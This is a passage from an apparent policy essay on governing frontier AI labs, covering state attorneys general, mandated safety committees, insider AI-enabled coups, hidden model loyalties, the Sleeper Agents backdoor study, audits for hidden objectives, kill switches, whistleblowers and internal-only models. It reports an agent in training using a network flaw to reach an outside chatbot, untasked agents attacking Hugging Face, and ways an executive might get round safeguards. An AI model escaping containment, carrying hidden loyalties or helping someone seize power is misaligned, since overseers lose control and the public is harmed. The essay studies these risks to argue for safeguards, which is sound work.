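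Pennsylvania's attorney general used these powers in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey. The company's founder, Milton Hershey, had left his fortune to the trust, which runs a school for poor children. The trust held about a third of the company's stock and 77 percent of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey, so the trustees decided to look for a buyer to spread the risk.

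Employees and residents of the town of Hershey protested, fearing for their jobs. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, was running for governor that fall. He asked a local court to block the sale, arguing that it would harm the community, although the trustees said his office had earlier encouraged them to diversify. In early September, a judge temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to any deal. Two weeks later, they voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley. That November, the state passed a law that made it harder for the trust to sell control.

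Fisher got a result in weeks, compared with years for Tornetta. But the trust existed to help poor children, and the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust more than $850 million. Unlike the children, the workers and their neighbors could vote in Pennsylvania. Fisher may have sincerely thought he was protecting the public, since a big employer's departure can ruin a town. Still, his decision suited his interests as a candidate so well that it is hard to know what he would have done in a year when he wasn't running.

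California and Delaware also elect their attorneys general. If OpenAI's Foundation tried to give up its control, one of them might stop it as quickly as Fisher stopped the Hershey trust. But an attorney general might be lenient with a company that employs thousands of voters and pays a lot of tax. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to the 2025 agreement. The two attorneys general could agree to those changes without consulting the people who had petitioned for the terms.

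### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their company law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would review the company's safety rules, recommend a compliance system to the full board and require regular audits. To help startups find members, the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could keep a list of willing researchers. Fan and Nguyen base the idea on the audit committees that listed American companies must already have to oversee their accounts.

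The proposal addresses a weakness. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on one executive's screenshots, and a committee with its own experts and regular audits would have had better information. Directors also couldn't abolish the committee if they found it inconvenient, because the law would require it.

They could still replace its members. At a company where the founder elects the board, the founder would in effect choose who sits on the committee. The proposal also doesn't let the committee stop anything, so the full board could ignore its advice, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release. Because the rule is for startups, it might not cover Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft.

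*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also points out that making boards more independent of shareholders doesn't protect them from pressure from employees and suppliers with a stake in the lab's profits. Three independent experts would have faced the same staff letter in 2023. They might have handled it better, particularly if an audit had given them evidence to show the staff.

Fan and Nguyen don't explain who would sue if a lab appointed a weak committee or ignored a strong one. Shareholders usually enforce company law, and they may not object to either. The rule would also apply only to companies incorporated in states that adopted it. If Delaware required a committee and Nevada did not, a founder who disliked the requirement could reincorporate in Nevada. Audit committees don't have this problem because federal law and stock exchange rules impose them on listed companies wherever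 they are incorporated.

A state could instead apply the rule to any lab that does business there and let its attorney general enforce it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already works roughly this way. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for breaking it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with that law and a European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's existing safety policy. The existing policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new framework mostly covers models it releases. If a law required a safety committee but let each lab write the committee's mandate, labs would probably write similarly narrow mandates.

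## Limits on who can command the models

Courts, attorneys general and boards of directors can act only once they know about a decision. At a frontier lab, that may be too late, because someone with privileged access to a very capable model could gain a great deal of power before any director knew there was a decision to vote on.

### Why a board vote may come too late

Suppose the chief executive of an AI lab has an employee start 10,000 copies of the lab's best unreleased model on a private project. A director hears a rumor and calls a board meeting at 48 hours' notice. If each copy works as fast as a skilled employee, the copies will have done 480,000 hours of work by the time the board meets, about what 240 people do in a year.

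That number of copies is realistic. OpenAI has put about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) on a single famous math problem, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

At the meeting, four of the seven directors can dismiss Imrie, but they can't take back what the copies have already sent out or undo their break-ins. They also need someone to carry out their decision. If Dahl is the only person who can stop the copies and sides with Imrie, the vote changes who is legally in charge but doesn't stop the copies.

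### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought made the best-known case for taking this danger seriously in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider heads of state and military officers as well as the leaders of AI labs, and argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power in three ways.

One way AI could help a single person seize power is by replacing people who might refuse orders. Nobody has ever seized a country alone. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers, analysts and administrators are mostly AI systems has fewer people to persuade, and there may be nobody left to refuse if those systems obey whoever runs them.

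Someone who controls a model's training could also give the model a hidden loyalty. It would seem to behave normally while favoring one person's interests. Government departments and companies might adopt it without knowing about the loyalty. If labs then used that model to help train the next one, the loyalty could spread to its successors.

Some evidence suggests that hidden behavior can survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and one method made some models better at hiding it. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that could serve somebody's interests undetected for years.

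Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They might then be better at planning, hacking and weapons research than anyone who tried to stop them, and outsiders might not know how far ahead they were. In a country with several strong labs and an alert government, they would have this advantage only if the other labs and the government had failed to notice their lead.

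### Objections and replies

A lab's chief executive has no army and a model can't arrest anyone, which for now is a good objection to the idea that someone like Imrie could take over a country. The objection is weaker when applied to a president who already commands the armed forces and is replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons. Someone could also do a lot of damage without a coup, for instance by using a model to spy on rivals or interfere with an election.

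Rival labs also have strong models, which could help governments and other companies defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues reply that a lead may grow quickly once AI does most AI research. A six-month lead might then mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today. Rivals and governments also can't prepare for a model they don't know about.

A person who ordered an AI system to take over a country might also be unable to rely on it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that if the system handed power back to that person, its developers would seem to have solved the problem of making it do what people want. But the commenter thinks an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

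Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry out the Hugging Face attack, which supports the view that today's systems are unreliable. That unreliability might deter a sensible plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway, and everybody else would suffer for the mistake. Unreliable systems therefore make a successful human coup less likely, but an attempt would still be dangerous.

No one at a lab is publicly known to have tried any of this. The report shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often, so a board can't get a probability from it. The case for acting early is that most of the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible loss, and that the person they restrain will accept them more readily before there is anything to gain by refusing.

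### Whom each safeguard restrains

Davidson and colleagues recommend several protections, and other researchers have proposed similar ones. Most of these protections work better against an engineer than against the engineer's boss.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains most | What a chief executive might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve sensitive uses and training changes | Engineers with privileged access | Appoint approvers who will agree |
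| Records that executives cannot alter | Anyone who relies on secrecy | Act before anyone reads them |
| Access for several teams | A faction that wants the best model to itself | Put allies in charge of every team |
| Outside audits | The people who train the model | Restrict what the auditors see |
| Model rules against seizing illegitimate power | Anyone using the ordinary model | Order a version without the rules |

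Under shared authorization, Dahl could not start 10,000 copies, switch off monitoring or change what a model learns without another person's approval. How much this helps depends on who may approve. Suppose each senior employee has a 10 percent chance of going along with an improper request, independently of the others. If the rule requires two named people, the chance that both agree is 1 percent. If any two of six can approve, the chance is about 11 percent, slightly higher than the 10 percent chance if the rule required only one named person. Imrie can also choose whom to ask, and may know which of the six are likely to agree.

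A short list of approvers could delay an urgent security fix if someone on it is asleep or on a plane. A lab could let one person stop a model and require two to start it or change it. Changes to the list would also need two approvers, or Imrie could get around the rule by replacing an approver who refused.

Records help because a plot inside a lab would probably depend on secrecy. A common way to protect them is to attach a short digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. If an outside body keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, it can tell when someone has rewritten earlier entries, even if that person had every password in the company. But the outside body has to compare the fingerprints and read the entries, and the records won't include instructions that never went through the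 recorded system.

Giving several teams access to the strongest model makes it harder for a small group to gain a private advantage. A safety team with access could use the model to look for a hidden loyalty or search the records for suspicious instructions. Davidson and colleagues also want independent parties outside the lab to have access. But each new group could leak or misuse the model, so a lab worried about theft will want to keep the number small. Calling everything confidential doesn't resolve this conflict between protecting the model and preventing a small group from gaining an advantage.

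The best evidence on audits comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. An auditor with only a customer's access may therefore miss a hidden objective. The test was small, and an insider trying to deceive auditors would presumably hide the objective more carefully.

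Rules trained into a model are meant to make it refuse orders that a soldier or clerk would have refused. They apply as soon as someone gives the order, without waiting for a board meeting. But the lab can train the rules out again, and labs already make versions of their models without the usual refusals to test what those models can do. If Imrie can order such a version, or retrain the ordinary one, the rules restrain only people with less authority. They would restrain Imrie too if training changes needed approval from people Imrie could not dismiss and auditors checked the model that the lab was actually running.

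### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted

Anthropic has published the most direct rule against its models helping its own leaders gain power. Its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, states that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay. A separate absolute rule forbids Claude from assisting attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

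To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Winning customers with a better product would normally count as legitimate, while rigging an election or secretly inserting a loyalty into a model would not. Some cases will be harder, such as when a real government issues an emergency order that ignores a court, and the model may have only one side's account of the facts.

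Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone is training it without authorization, but not to deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being shut down or retrained. I think this is the right choice while nobody can verify a model's judgment, since a model that resisted bad orders might also resist good ones. But it means an official decision to remove the rule would probably succeed.

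Critics have focused on Anthropic's control over its own constitution. *The Enlightened Absolutists* praises the document as thoughtful but notes that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Lawfare objects to the name on similar grounds, because a constitution normally protects people by limiting the power of whoever rules them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* is more favorable, calling the document the most sophisticated of its kind. These judgments are compatible, because the constitution can be well written and still bind Anthropic only as long as Anthropic chooses to keep it.

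There is no public case of Claude refusing an order from Anthropic's leadership to help concentrate power, or of the leadership accepting such a refusal. The constitution doesn't necessarily cover specialized models that Anthropic trains, and the model that matters most in a power grab might well be one of these.

OpenAI has put more of its effort into procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, the model trains without an internet connection. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. At this stage, the company monitors all use of its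 frontier models and applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version.

A review before staff use is better than a review before release, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. But the review may not bind the chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommended safeguards, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", with oversight from the Foundation's safety committee. The November account keeps the group and the committee, but there is no public example of either stopping a model that Altman wanted staff to use.

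OpenAI also says in *Control Room* that it can halt a research job. Its system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. The halt works on the computers that run the models, so a researcher can't avoid it by leaving an off switch out of a program.

An incident on September 20 suggests that 35 seconds isn't the main delay. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an external chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Even an instant halt would have saved little of that time if people were still deciding whether to use it.

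The halt system restrains runaway agents and careless researchers, but it restrains a chief executive only if someone else can order the halt and the chief executive can't order a restart. It could even add to the power of someone who misused it, by making it easy to stop a team whose work they found inconvenient.

In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and feedback. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. A written case would at least let a later investigator compare it with what happened.

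Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at its task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October, Nadella argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

These rules address a model that disobeys people but don't by themselves address a person who gives it bad orders. Perfect obedience would make the problem described in *AI-Enabled Coups* worse. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no record of how well it restrains anyone, including Nadella.

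### Staff who speak up

Directors who can't monitor the models themselves depend on employees to tell them what is happening, and employees may have good reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company and threatened to take back vested shares from those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and Altman apologized.

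California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. A lab may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

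Once an employee shows in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees.

The California law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a model that helps make a mass-casualty weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. If a chief executive personally directed a model to spy on directors and rivals, an employee might struggle to show that this qualified. The employee might still be protected by other California laws, which cover people who report crimes to the authorities. Someone who saw a suspicious but lawful change to the model's training would be in a worse position.

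Staff can also leave and speak publicly. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control, and was invited to a New York City Council hearing the following month. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. Resigning gets attention, but former staff lose access to the systems and can't report on what happens next.

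By August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and two other senior figures in its safety work, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). All three would have been well placed to notice a problem, but their departures don't show that anyone silenced them.

### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested they might have shared material with an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

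The researchers published a letter about their dismissal on October 8. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI said it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

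CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded the next day, saying "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared or which policies they had broken.

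Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since a researcher can have a serious safety concern and also send an evaluator something the company had good reason to protect. A lab that let any employee decide which secrets to share would struggle to protect its models from theft. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, and the people it dismissed had been helping an outside body examine one of its worst failures.

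SB 53 may not help them much. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so the law does not expressly protect disclosures to it. They might have a better case if they had first raised the same concern internally and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, but it isn't publicly known whether that happened.

The effect on other staff is the same whichever account is true. The researchers feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to say will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator's report will then be more reassuring. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having someone outside management review the evidence and publish a finding with the secrets removed. Its current disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication,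 but the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders, settles any disagreement.

Staff do not always favor restraint. In 2023, for example, OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. And if AI agents do most of a lab's research, fewer people will see each training run, and it will be easier to choose those people for their loyalty.

### Models that never leave the lab

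On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

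A lab has a sensible reason to hold back a model that can break into well-defended networks, because releasing it would give that ability to criminals as well as defenders. But keeping the model internal also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Thousands of outside researchers and millions of customers test a public model, and some of them will notice if it seems to favor someone. An internal model may have a few hundred users, all of whom work for the same chief executive.

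Many existing rules apply most clearly when a lab releases a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with SB 53, covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That coverage is aimed at models that escape control, not at models that do exactly what an executive tells them to. SB 53 does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers make those assessments themselves.

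A lab that sells its best model has to tell customers roughly what the model can do, and competitors can buy access and test it. If the lab uses the model only for its own research, or to trade and negotiate on its own behalf, it can profit without telling anyone what the model can do, and investors may be happy with that.

A lab that keeps a model off the market could still limit the danger by giving trusted outside evaluators the same access as its own researchers, telling the government that the model exists, and reporting to the board every week on who has used it and for what. Most of the directors reading that report would normally owe their seats to the Trust at Anthropic, while at SpaceX they would owe them to Musk.
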